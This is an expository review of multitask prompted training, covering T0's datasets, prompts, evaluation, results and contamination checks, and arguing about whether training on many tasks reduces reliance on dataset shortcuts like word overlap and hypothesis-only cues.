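# Multitask Prompted Training, Zero-Shot Generalisation and Dataset-Specific Shortcuts

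## Dataset shortcuts and the argument for training on many tasks

Multitask prompted training means fine-tuning a pretrained language model on many datasets at once. Researchers rewrite each dataset as natural-language prompts and answers, train the model on the whole mixture, and test it on held-out tasks, which are kinds of task with no dataset in the mixture. The method is an early form of instruction tuning. One of its first large trials produced T0, a model that the open research collaboration BigScience released in 2021.

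Some of the interest in multitask prompted training comes from a weakness in the older practice of training and testing a model on a single dataset. A model can score well there by learning a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts the labels without doing the task. The shortcut works because of a *dataset artifact*, a regularity in the data that usually results from how people collected it. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) formally defines an artifact as a feature f(x) of the input x that correlates with the label y in the dataset D but not in D*, the true distribution of cases. Nobody has access to D*, so the definition relies on a thought experiment in which expert annotators label a careful sample of the inputs that the model will meet in use. A model trained on a dataset that contains an artifact may or may not exploit it.

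Ordinary testing does not reveal shortcuts because researchers usually split one dataset into training and test parts, so both contain the same artifacts. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that a model that relies on these artifacts scores well until it is tested on data without them. Partial-input tests and challenge sets avoid this problem, and both have well-known examples in natural language inference.

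### Labels guessed from half the input

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the hypothesis might be true given the premise. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). Each worker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis per label.

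Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most frequent label. On SNLI it reached 67.0% accuracy, against 34.3% for the most frequent label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against 35.4% and 35.2%. This is a *partial-input test*, which removes a part of the input that the task requires and checks whether a model can still predict the labels. The same test works in speech processing, where a classifier that can predict the class from only the silent parts of a recording must be using the recording conditions.

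The clues came from the workers' habits. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis in SNLI is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which omits gender and makes the number less exact. The neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction adds a "not". Gururangan and colleagues found these patterns across the dataset. They also found that about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailed. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a hypothesis entailed by two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most indicative of entailment in the dataset.

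To test whether models that read both sentences use such a leak, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into Easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. The gap suggests that the model relied on cues in the hypothesis, but shortcuts may not account for all of it, because the Easy examples also contain real inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal".

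*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a related test, in which models trained on full MultiNLI pairs were given items with the premise deleted. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, scored 35.5% and 35.7%, about what a model would score by always choosing the most frequent label, while one older recurrent network scored 45%. BERT may have relied less on the hypothesis, but it may also have handled an empty premise badly because it never saw one in training, so a score near chance does not rule out reliance on the hypothesis. Partial-input tests give stronger evidence when they compare datasets. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for instance, found that hypothesis-only models did well on SNLI and MultiNLI but poorly on its new dataset.

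### Word overlap taken as entailment

Some shortcuts depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so no hypothesis-only test can detect them. For example, a worker can quickly write an entailed hypothesis by deleting a few words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model can learn from this pattern that a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words.

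In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time where it applies. Training examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong label are called *counterexamples*. These were weak because in 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can fit such pairs by learning another rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

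To find out whether models had learned the overlap rule, McCoy and colleagues built a *challenge set*, a test set on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. They called it HANS. One of its items reads:

> Premise: The doctors visited the lawyer.
> Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctors.

A premise can contain every word of a hypothesis without entailing it. HANS tests three versions of the rule that overlap means entailment, in which the hypothesis is made of the premise's words, is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or is a complete grammatical unit of it. For each version, the researchers wrote five sentence patterns where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each pattern, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that made plausible sentences with either noun as the subject, so that a model could not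 succeed by rejecting absurd sentences. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

They then tested four models trained on MNLI, and all four answered "entailment" almost every time. Accuracy was close to perfect where that answer was right and below 10% in most cases where it was wrong, with chance at 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on overlap items but still got 0% on sentences that swap subject and object, as in the example above. BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since other researchers had found the same version good at subject–verb agreement, which requires that distinction.

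The same shortcut turns up in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same. Its standard dataset, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), holds some 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 pairs consist of exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, made a challenge set of pairs that share nearly all their words, among them:

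> Can a bad person become good?
> Can a good person become bad?

Zhang and colleagues produced such pairs with a program that replaced the words of a real sentence with slots for their parts of speech, refilled the slots with the same words in another order, and kept the result if a language model scored it about as natural as the original. This yields mostly non-paraphrases, so they added pairs made by translating sentences into German and back, which are mostly paraphrases, to the part of PAWS drawn from Wikipedia. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

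BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP and 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Since 31.3% of those pairs are paraphrases, a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored about the same. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the PAWS score to 85% without lowering the QQP score. So BERT could learn to attend to word order, but doing well on QQP hardly required it. Challenge sets like PAWS can provide such evidence only for shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

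### Two claims about unseen and mixed data

Adding counterexamples by hand fixes one known shortcut at a time. Training on many tasks might fix shortcuts without anyone having to identify them. The argument for this depends on two claims, one about datasets the model has never trained on and one about datasets in the training mixture, and each needs its own evidence.

The *no-exposure claim* is that a model that has never trained on a dataset cannot have learned that dataset's artifacts from its training split. The claim applies to *zero-shot* testing, in which the model has not trained on the task and sees no examples of it in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the claim for language in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. They argued that the danger of spurious correlations grows with the power of the model and the narrowness of its training data,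 so fine-tuning a large model on one small dataset is risky. They listed avoiding spurious correlations as an advantage of the zero-shot setting, "unless they occur very broadly" in the pretraining text. They offered this as a reason to expect robustness, not as a measurement.

The clearest statement of the argument is in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which presented the image-and-text model CLIP. The paper argues that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns specific to one distribution, "since it is not trained on that distribution". It also reports that image classifiers trained on the standard dataset ImageNet lose accuracy on other collections of natural images, and that zero-shot CLIP reduced that loss by up to 75%. When the researchers fitted a classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose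 by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly. This would be expected if much of the gain came from patterns specific to ImageNet. The researchers asked whether it did but said they had no confident answer, and they noted that the size and variety of CLIP's training data could also explain its robustness.

The claim is close to a truism only if it includes the words "from its training split", because a model can learn the same rule from other data. The CLIP researchers warned in a footnote that a model can still exploit correlations common to its pretraining and test data. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) followed this up by looking for CLIP's own shortcuts rather than ImageNet's. One CLIP model, tested zero-shot, recognised polar bears 97.62% of the time against snow and 70.91% against grass. It had learned to associate polar bears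 with snow even though it had never trained on the test set.

The *dilution claim* is that training a model on many datasets together discourages it from relying on a rule that works in one dataset but fails in others. Two published arguments are similar but not identical to this claim. *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (2020) assumes that reliable correlations stay equally strong across different parts of the data, while spurious ones vary, for example between groups of annotators. Its method keeps the parts separate during training and penalises the model for relying on correlations that vary. Ordinary mixing shuffles all the examples together without this penalty, so it favours whatever works best on average.

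In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) make the closest argument about language, stressing the value of diverse data against spurious correlations. They trained models on a target dataset together with related ones and reported gains on challenge sets. They suggest that the related datasets help the model learn more from the few counterexamples already in the target dataset, rather than outweighing the shortcut. MNLI has 727 of these counterexamples, by a count higher than that of McCoy and colleagues, and QQP has 247. If they are right, adding related datasets would do little for a target dataset with no counterexamples.

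Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues make neither claim in the T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They found that the training improves performance on held-out tasks and, with some qualification, that a wider range of prompts makes the model less sensitive to wording. They declared themselves "agnostic" about why prompts help, and they do not claim in the main text that T0 is free of dataset artifacts. Readers who take T0's results as evidence against shortcuts are making an additional inference, which differs by task. It would have to rest on the no-exposure claim for NLI, which T0 never trained on, while only the dilution claim could support it for paraphrase identification, which T0 did train on.

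### A constructed example with four datasets

A hypothetical example with four datasets of equal size, each with two labels, shows when dilution works. Word overlap predicts the label 95% of the time in dataset A, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, in the other three. A rule based on meaning is right 90% of the time in all four and fails only on hard cases.

A model that trains only on A and can use only one rule will choose overlap, which is right 95% of the time, over meaning, which is right 90% of the time. Across all four datasets, overlap is right (95 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 61.25% of the time and meaning 90%, so meaning is the better rule. The table also includes a mixed strategy and a case in which all four datasets have the artifact.

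| Training data (constructed example) | Overlap everywhere | Meaning everywhere | Overlap on A, meaning elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| A and three datasets without the artifact | 61.25% | 90% | 91.25% |
| Four datasets, all with the artifact | 95% | 90% | 91.25% |

The argument can fail in two ways. In the second row, a model that can tell which dataset an example comes from does better still by using overlap on A and meaning elsewhere, averaging (95 + 90 + 90 + 90) / 4 = 91.25%. Training then favours keeping the shortcut and confining it to A. Such a model would get every HANS-like item wrong in A's wording and 90% of them right in any other wording. In the third row, overlap is right 95% of the time across the whole mixture, so adding more datasets of the same kind does not make the shortcut any less accurate.

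The proportions of the mix also matter. If A supplied more than about 89% of the pooled examples, the overlap rule would again be more accurate than the meaning rule, even if the other datasets were free of the artifact. If three of the four equal datasets had the artifact, overlap would be right 83.75% of the time, which is worse than a meaning rule that is right 90% of the time but better than one that is right 80% of the time. A weak model, for which meaning is hard to learn, is therefore more likely to keep using the shortcut than a strong one.

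The example overstates the benefit of mixing, because real models weigh several cues at once and do not have to choose a single rule. If the two rules make their errors independently, the meaning-based answer in the pooled data of the second row is correct about 93% of the time when overlap agrees with it and 85% when overlap disagrees. A model that outputs probabilities lowers its training loss by using that difference, so the model keeps overlap as a secondary cue. Experiments with image classifiers in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) suggest that this is a practical concern. The models relied on a biased feature even when the bias in training was very low (52 to 60% in the synthetic experiments).

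The source of an example is often easy to recognise. Each prompt comes from a template, a reusable text with slots for the dataset's fields, and the template may reveal the dataset. In one template that Webson and colleagues used for QQP, the writer introduces himself as an administrator on Quora. *When More is Less* (2023) documents a case of harm in medical imaging, in which Compton, Zhang and colleagues combined chest X-rays from pairs of hospitals. In 43% of settings, the model trained on both hospitals did worse on its worst-served group of patients than a model trained on one hospital alone. Images from each hospital carry recognisable marks, and when a disease is more common at one hospital than at the other, those marks predict the disease. Mixing the data created this shortcut, since a model could not have learned it from either hospital's data alone. Balancing the data helped in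 some cases but not in others.

Datasets are also likely to share artifacts. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that any NLI dataset made by MNLI's crowdsourcing method would make the overlap rule attractive. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues (2018) found hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of ten NLI datasets, although that alone does not show that the six contain the same clues. Datasets for different tasks can share artifacts too. Where all the words match, the label is "entailment" about 89% of the time in MNLI and "paraphrase" about 80% of the time in QQP, and once both datasets are written as prompts, the answer in either case can be "yes". A model could learn from QQP to answer "yes" whenever the words match, and then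 do the same on an NLI test without having trained on any NLI examples.

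## T0: training on dozens of prompted datasets and testing on unseen tasks

BigScience built T0 to test an idea about why language models can do tasks that nobody trained them to do. Webson and colleagues noticed that ordinary pretraining text contains some tasks explicitly. For example, many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is the same data someone would use to train a question-answering model. They hypothesised that this accidental supervision plays a large part in a big model's zero-shot ability. If so, deliberate supervision on many tasks might produce the same ability in a smaller model. The name, pronounced "T Zero", alludes to "T5 for zero-shot", after the Google language model that the researchers started from.

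The main experiments measured performance on held-out tasks and sensitivity to prompt wording. They did not measure reliance on shortcuts, so evidence on shortcuts has to come from results the researchers collected for other purposes.

### Turning datasets into prompts

The researchers collected 62 English datasets, leaving out those that need knowledge of specialist fields such as biomedicine, and sorted them into 12 tasks. Eight tasks supplied training data: paraphrase identification, sentiment analysis, topic classification, summarisation, turning structured data into text, and three kinds of question answering. They held out the other four for testing: NLI, coreference resolution (deciding what a pronoun refers to), word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) and sentence completion.

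Webson and colleagues sorted datasets into tasks mostly by format. Question answering therefore counts as three tasks, depending on whether the model must answer from memory, copy the answer from a passage or pick it from a list. They concede that sorting by content would make more sense in principle, since most people would call a history exam and a physics exam different tasks whatever the format, but they found no clear way to do it. Datasets that are supposed to test common sense, for instance, range from physical intuition to American cultural norms.

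To turn the datasets into prompts, BigScience put out an open call for templates. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries wrote them, using a tool that showed a live preview of each template filled in with real examples. A template had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. The organisers removed templates that required counting or numbering, so a model answers by copying words from a passage instead of giving their position. Otherwise they encouraged variety. Some templates reverse a task, for example by asking for a document that fits a given summary, and the researchers used these only for training. When the final version of the paper appeared, the collection, called the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, or about 12 per dataset.

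An example from RTE, a small NLI dataset with two labels, shows how a template works. The premise is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." and the hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." One of the RTE templates reads: Suppose {premise} Can we infer that "{hypothesis}"? Yes or no? Filling the two slots gives the model's input:

> Suppose No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no?

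The dataset stores the correct label as 1. The template lists "Yes" at position 0 and "No" at position 1, so the target answer is "No". This item also breaks the word-overlap rule.

Other templates use different answer words. CB, a very small NLI dataset with three labels, has 15 templates, and the word for entailment is "Yes", "True", "Always", "Correct" or "Guaranteed", depending on the template.

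### Training on a capped mixture

T5 consists of an encoder, which processes an input text, and a decoder, which generates an output text. Google pretrained it to fill gaps in text from C4, a collection of web pages, using a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Filling gaps is not much like answering a prompt, so the BigScience researchers built T0 from T5+LM, a version that Lester and colleagues (2021) had trained to continue ordinary text, using a further 100 billion tokens. The largest T5+LM model has 11 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, the model receives a prompt, and each update raises the probability it assigns to the target answer. One run took about 27 hours on a large cluster of Google's chips.

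Researchers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the best. Webson and colleagues chose by the scores on the validation splits of the training datasets, because choosing by the score on a held-out task would let information about that task leak into the model.

T0's training mixture pools and shuffles the examples from all its datasets, so each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Because the sizes differ by a factor of about a hundred, any dataset with more than 500,000 examples counts as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates. For example, if two datasets have ten templates each, one with 2,000,000 examples counts as having 500,000 / 10 = 50,000, while one with 400,000 is under the limit and counts in full. T0 would therefore train on eight times as many examples from the smaller dataset.

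The cap matters for the dilution claim because that claim depends on the proportions of the mixture. It stops a few huge datasets from dominating, but it does nothing to dilute an artifact in a dataset just below the limit, such as Quora Question Pairs, which has about 400,000 pairs.

The researchers trained three main versions. T0 used 39 datasets. T0+ added ten that Brown and colleagues had used to test GPT-3: nine question-answering datasets and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset. T0++ also added six of the eight datasets in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. It left out RTE and CB, which are NLI datasets, so NLI remained a held-out task for all three versions. But T0++ trained on at least one dataset from each of the other three tasks held out from T0.

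### Scoring answers without choosing a prompt

The main test used 11 datasets from the four held-out tasks, counting the three rounds of ANLI (the Adversarial NLI dataset) separately. Webson and colleagues chose NLI as a held-out task partly because most people find it intuitive to classify sentence pairs as entailment or contradiction, even though hardly anyone has been taught to do it.

T0 does not have to write its answer freely in these tests. The researchers used *rank classification*, in which they list the permitted answers, compute the probability that the model assigns to each one after the prompt, and take the most probable as its prediction. For an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, following a prompt x, the score is the log-likelihood:

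log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.02 and "No" a probability of 0.01, the prediction is "Yes", even though the model would almost certainly have written something else. The method therefore measures which answer option the model finds more probable, and a model that can't produce answers in the expected form can still score well.

The scores have no correction for length, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. An ending of ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores about −6.9, and an ending of fourteen tokens with a probability of 0.55 each scores about −8.4, so the shorter ending ranks higher even though each of its tokens is less likely. The effect should be small for "Yes" and "No" but could matter in sentence completion, where the options are whole phrases.

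For each dataset, the researchers ran every P3 prompt written for the dataset's original task. They reported the median accuracy and the *interquartile range*, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of accuracy across prompts. A small range means that wording makes little difference. They did not pick the best prompt, because that would require labelled examples of the held-out task and the test would no longer be zero-shot.

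### Results on the held-out tasks

T0 had a higher median accuracy than its base model on all 11 datasets. The table's T5+LM column shows results for the base model without prompted training. The next two columns show results for models that Webson and colleagues trained on T0's 39 datasets with fewer prompts.

| Dataset (number of answers to choose from) | T5+LM | One prompt per dataset | 5.7 prompts on average | T0 (8.03 prompts) |
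|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, inference (2) | 51.81 | 79.24 | 74.91 | 81.23 |
| CB, inference (3) | 33.93 | 50.89 | 64.29 | 78.57 |
| ANLI round 1, inference (3) | 32.85 | 40.05 | 43.20 | 44.70 |
| ANLI round 2, inference (3) | 32.90 | 38.20 | 38.60 | 39.40 |
| ANLI round 3, inference (3) | 33.75 | 39.33 | 38.58 | 42.42 |
| COPA, completion (2) | 55.00 | 87.50 | 91.69 | 90.79 |
| Story Cloze, completion (2) | 48.85 | 93.00 | 95.88 | 94.71 |
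| HellaSwag, completion (4) | 27.73 | 33.27 | 35.20 | 33.65 |
| WSC, coreference (2) | 57.69 | 56.25 | 63.46 | 64.42 |
| Winogrande, coreference (2) | 50.71 | 57.22 | 58.80 | 60.46 |
| WiC, word sense (2) | 50.24 | 54.94 | 54.94 | 57.21 |

T5+LM is close to random guessing on most of these datasets. T0 scores far higher on RTE, CB, COPA and Story Cloze, but only modestly higher on HellaSwag, Winogrande, WiC and the three rounds of ANLI. This is good evidence of better transfer to new tasks, because the two models share an architecture and pretraining and were tested on the same prompts. Size also made a difference. A smaller version of T0, with 3 billion parameters, reached 85.09% on Story Cloze and 64.08% on RTE but scored about a third, which is chance level, on all three rounds of ANLI.

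T0 also matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on all of the 11 datasets except HellaSwag and Winogrande, although the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is about 16 times its size. This comparison is less controlled than the one with T5+LM because T0 and GPT-3 differ in architecture and pretraining data. Brown and colleagues also reported one prompt's score per dataset, whereas the BigScience researchers reported the median over many prompts. This difference probably favoured GPT-3, because Webson and colleagues suspected that each GPT-3 score came from the best prompt after some manual tuning.

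The T0 researchers tested GPT-3's sensitivity to prompt wording by running ten RTE prompts through OpenAI's public interface, on what they took to be the same model Brown and colleagues had used. Brown and colleagues' own prompt scored 58.8%, against the published 63.5%. The other nine had a median of 52.96%, close to chance, and an interquartile range of 1.28 points. The researchers took this as a sign that T0 may be more robust to wording. A small interquartile range means little on its own, since GPT-3's scores hardly varied because nearly all of them were near chance.

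A second test used 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection meant to test unusual skills. T0 beat T5+LM on all 14, but often by very little. Accuracy rose from 38.29% to 64.73% on a fact-checking task called Vitamin C, and from 31.00% to 55.40% on Logical Deduction, which requires working out the order of a set of objects. On Syllogisms, which requires judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, it rose only from 50.04% to 51.79%. So although T0 scored well on RTE, it showed no clear ability to judge formal arguments.

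### More prompts and more datasets

Two further experiments varied the training prompts and the training datasets separately. In the first, the researchers kept the same 39 datasets and changed the average number of prompts per dataset: none (the base model), 1, 5.7 and 8.03. The 5.7 average includes every prompt for the original tasks, and the 8.03 average also includes prompts that change the task. The trained models all had the same number of training steps.

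Much of the improvement came with the first prompt. Training with one prompt per dataset accounts for 27 of the 29 points separating T5+LM from T0 on RTE, and 44 of the 46 on Story Cloze. On CB, however, well over half of the gain came from additional prompts. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on eight of 11 datasets and narrowed the interquartile range on seven. By the researchers' count, adding the task-changing prompts raised the median on nine and narrowed the range on eight. Still, a model trained with a single wording per dataset already transferred to most of the held-out tasks. Lower sensitivity to wording also doesn't establish that a model follows instructions, which later experiments tested by giving T0 irrelevant and misleading ones.

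The second experiment compared T0, T0+ and T0++ on the five NLI datasets, the only ones in the main test that belong to a held-out task for all three models. These are the median accuracies in the table of full results:

| Dataset | T0 (39 datasets) | T0+ (49) | T0++ (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 81.23 | 64.98 | 84.84 |
| CB | 78.57 | 71.43 | 83.93 |
| ANLI round 1 | 44.70 | 45.80 | 49.80 |
| ANLI round 2 | 39.40 | 41.10 | 44.50 |
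| ANLI round 3 | 42.42 | 41.17 | 46.42 |

Webson and colleagues write that the median rose on all five datasets when they increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49, but the table shows it falling on three of them, including a 16-point drop on RTE. They do not mention the discrepancy. In both the text and the table, the median rose on all five when the number of training datasets increased from 49 to 55.

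Chance could account for two of the three falls. The drop on CB is four items in a validation split of only 56, and the drop on the third round of ANLI is about 15 items in 1,200. On RTE, T0+ answered about 45 fewer of the 277 items correctly, which is too many for sampling error to explain. Mean accuracy on RTE fell almost as far as the median, from 80.83% to 67.47%, so the use of the median does not explain the drop either.

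The sentence and the table may come from different runs. The paper went through three versions between October 2021 and March 2022, and a revision may have updated one and missed the other. A smaller mismatch supports this explanation. When the task-changing prompts were added, the median rose on nine datasets according to the text but on eight according to the table. The fall on RTE may also be real. Nearly all of the ten datasets that T0+ added are for question answering, and more practice at picking from lists and recalling facts could have weakened the model's yes-or-no judgements. The six that T0++ added include BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, much like RTE. If so, the choice of datasets mattered more than their number. The paper reports no repeated runs, which might have shown how much RTE accuracy varies between training runs.

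"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" concluded that training on more datasets raises median performance but does not consistently make a model less sensitive to prompt wording. The interquartile range of scores across prompts narrowed on only one of the five evaluation datasets after the first addition of training datasets, and on two after the second. On BIG-bench, T0++ beat T0 on ten of the 14 tasks, but accuracy on Logical Deduction fell from 55.40% to 43.60%. More evidence on the effect of adding tasks comes from the line of work that includes FLAN, a Google model from the same period that used much the same method.

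### How new the held-out tasks were

The results count as transfer only if the held-out tasks were new to the model. This is most open to dispute for NLI, which was held out, because T0 was trained on paraphrase identification, and both tasks involve judging how the meanings of two sentences relate. Some critics thought the researchers should have held out both.

Webson and colleagues disagreed for two reasons. First, a paraphrase requires entailment in both directions, while NLI requires it in only one. One of them read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. Second, they cited Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2020), who found that training a model on Quora Question Pairs before RTE gave worse results than training on RTE alone.

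These are reasonable replies to the charge that T0 had in effect been trained on NLI, but they do not address the separate worry that T0 could carry the word-overlap shortcut from Quora to NLI. That shortcut gives the right answer whenever an entailed hypothesis merely leaves out part of its premise, even though such a pair is not a paraphrase. The finding of Pruksachatkun and colleagues does not rule this out either, because a wrong rule carried over from Quora could be one reason their RTE results got worse. Their models were also later trained on RTE, whereas T0 never was.

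Other task boundaries are also unclear, as the researchers acknowledge. A question-answering dataset may contain questions about entailment or coreference, and they considered it impractical to check every dataset for them. ReCoRD, for example, counts as question answering because the model copies its answer from a passage, but answering any of its questions means working out what something refers to. It is in the training mixture for T0++ but not for T0. The researchers held out sentence completion because choosing the most plausible continuation of a text is hard to separate from the informal inference that most NLI datasets test.

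A model's pretraining text may also have contained the test items themselves. To check for this, the researchers split each test example into blocks of 16 tokens and searched C4 for exact copies of each block. Any shared passage of 32 tokens must contain a complete block, so the search could not miss a match that long, though it also found shorter ones. They then inspected the matches by hand.

Most datasets had very few matches: 1 in 250 for CB, 3 in 1,871 for Story Cloze and none in 1,767 for Winogrande. HellaSwag had 912 in 10,000, and matches are a bigger problem there because the correct ending comes from the same web page as the beginning. For the NLI datasets, the researchers searched for premises and hypotheses separately. About a third of ANLI's premises appeared in C4, but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses did, and a model cannot have memorised the answer to a pair that never appeared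 together in its training data.

RTE had more matching hypotheses (156 of 3,000, or 5.2%), mostly short factual statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Webson and colleagues note that pretraining could help on these if factual knowledge helps with the task. A model that learned such a fact in pretraining may answer "yes" without using the premise, a shortcut of the kind that partial-input tests detect. The search was for copied text, so it could not have found the looser regularities that make up most dataset artifacts, such as a link between negation and contradiction.

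### Evidence about shortcuts

The researchers did not report results on HANS or run T0 with the premises deleted, so the paper does not directly test the best-known NLI shortcuts. The closest substitute is ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses that a trained model got wrong, over three rounds with progressively stronger models. Rules that worked for those models should work less well on ANLI than on an ordinary dataset. T0 gained 29 points over its base model on RTE and 45 on CB, but only 6 to 12 on the ANLI rounds. The smaller gains on ANLI are consistent with T0 owing some of its success on RTE and CB to simple cues, but they could also appear if T0 used no shortcuts, because writers trying to defeat a model tend to produce harder items that need more knowledge and longer reasoning.

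The difference in score between a model trained on a dataset and one that wasn't can be hard to interpret, as HellaSwag shows. Each item gives the beginning of a short text and four possible endings. T0's median score was 33.65%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while T0+, whose mixture includes HellaSwag's training set, reached 85.79%. But when Webson and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and gave T0 only the text to continue, it scored 57.93%, which closed almost half of the 52-point gap without any training. T0 could already choose many of the right endings, but the instruction had lowered its score, so the full gap doesn't measure what a model can learn from the dataset's peculiarities.

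The remaining 28 points may come from real skill at choosing endings, practice with the prompt format, help from the other nine datasets in T0+, or artifacts. Artifacts are plausible because a language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and a model trained on thousands of them could learn to recognise machine-written text. Testing T0+ on the endings alone would show how well it can score using such cues, but the researchers did not report that test.

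The paper's clearest measurement of a shortcut uses WinoBias, a coreference test for gender stereotypes. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation, then refers to one of them with a pronoun. The pronoun matches the gender stereotype for that person's occupation in half of the items and contradicts it in the other half. A model that used only stereotypes would get the first half right and the second half wrong, so the difference in accuracy indicates how much a model relies on them.

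WinoBias has two types of item. Type 1 requires some knowledge of the world. In the made-up sentence "The mechanic hired the receptionist because she had good references", "she" refers to the receptionist because applicants need references. In type 2, grammar determines what the pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic called the receptionist and thanked her", "her" cannot refer to the mechanic, since that would require "herself". Replacing "she" with "he" and "her" with "him" gives the anti-stereotyped versions.

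Webson and colleagues tested several models with six prompts each. The mean accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped items was smaller for T0 than for the model trained with one prompt per dataset, at 6.0 points versus 13.2 on type 1 and 2.8 versus 8.0 on type 2. More varied training prompts were therefore associated with less reliance on stereotypes. On type 1, the gap narrowed mostly because accuracy fell on the stereotyped items. T0 got 68.0% of those right and 61.9% of the anti-stereotyped ones, so it seems to have used the stereotype less without using much else in its place. On type 2, accuracy rose on the anti-stereotyped items, as it should if a model relies more on grammar.

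Adding datasets did not help further. The type 1 gap was 9.4 points for T0+ and 7.9 for T0++, both larger than T0's. The researchers give no WinoBias scores for T5+LM, so one cannot tell whether multitask prompted training weakened or strengthened the model's reliance on stereotypes. The stereotypes also probably came from the pretraining text and not from any one dataset in the mixture. The results are therefore better evidence of how training affects a model's existing habit than of whether mixing datasets prevents a model from picking up a new one.

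T0++ also answered "yes" both when the researchers asked whether the earth is flat and when they asked whether vaccines cause autism. They presented these answers as examples of output that repeats conspiracy theories. The answers would also fit a general preference for "yes", though two are too few to show one. Such a preference could help or hurt on an NLI dataset, depending on how many of its pairs are entailed.

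T0's training mixture also makes it hard to attribute any resistance to shortcuts to breadth, because four of the 39 datasets are adversarial. One is PAWS, which cannot serve as an independent challenge set for T0 because T0 trained on it. The other three make up AdversarialQA, a collection of questions that people wrote to defeat three different reading-comprehension models. Zhang and colleagues had already corrected most of BERT's errors on PAWS by adding PAWS pairs to its training data, with no other tasks involved. If T0 turned out to handle shared words well, in paraphrase or in NLI, PAWS alone might be the reason. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained on only the other 35 datasets, but every prompted model in the paper, from the one with a single prompt per dataset to T0++, trained on all four adversarial ones.

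## FLAN and its successors: what adding more tasks does

Google researchers published FLAN in September 2021, a month before T0. FLAN used almost the same method as T0 on a much larger model, and one of its results seemed to contradict T0's. Other groups then raised the number of training tasks from dozens to more than a thousand. Most of this work measured average scores on new tasks, and very little of it tested for shortcuts.

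### FLAN's design and results

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had pretrained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. LaMDA-PT is a *decoder-only* model, which treats the prompt and the answer as one continuous text and predicts each token from the tokens before it. The researchers sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, as some of T0's do.

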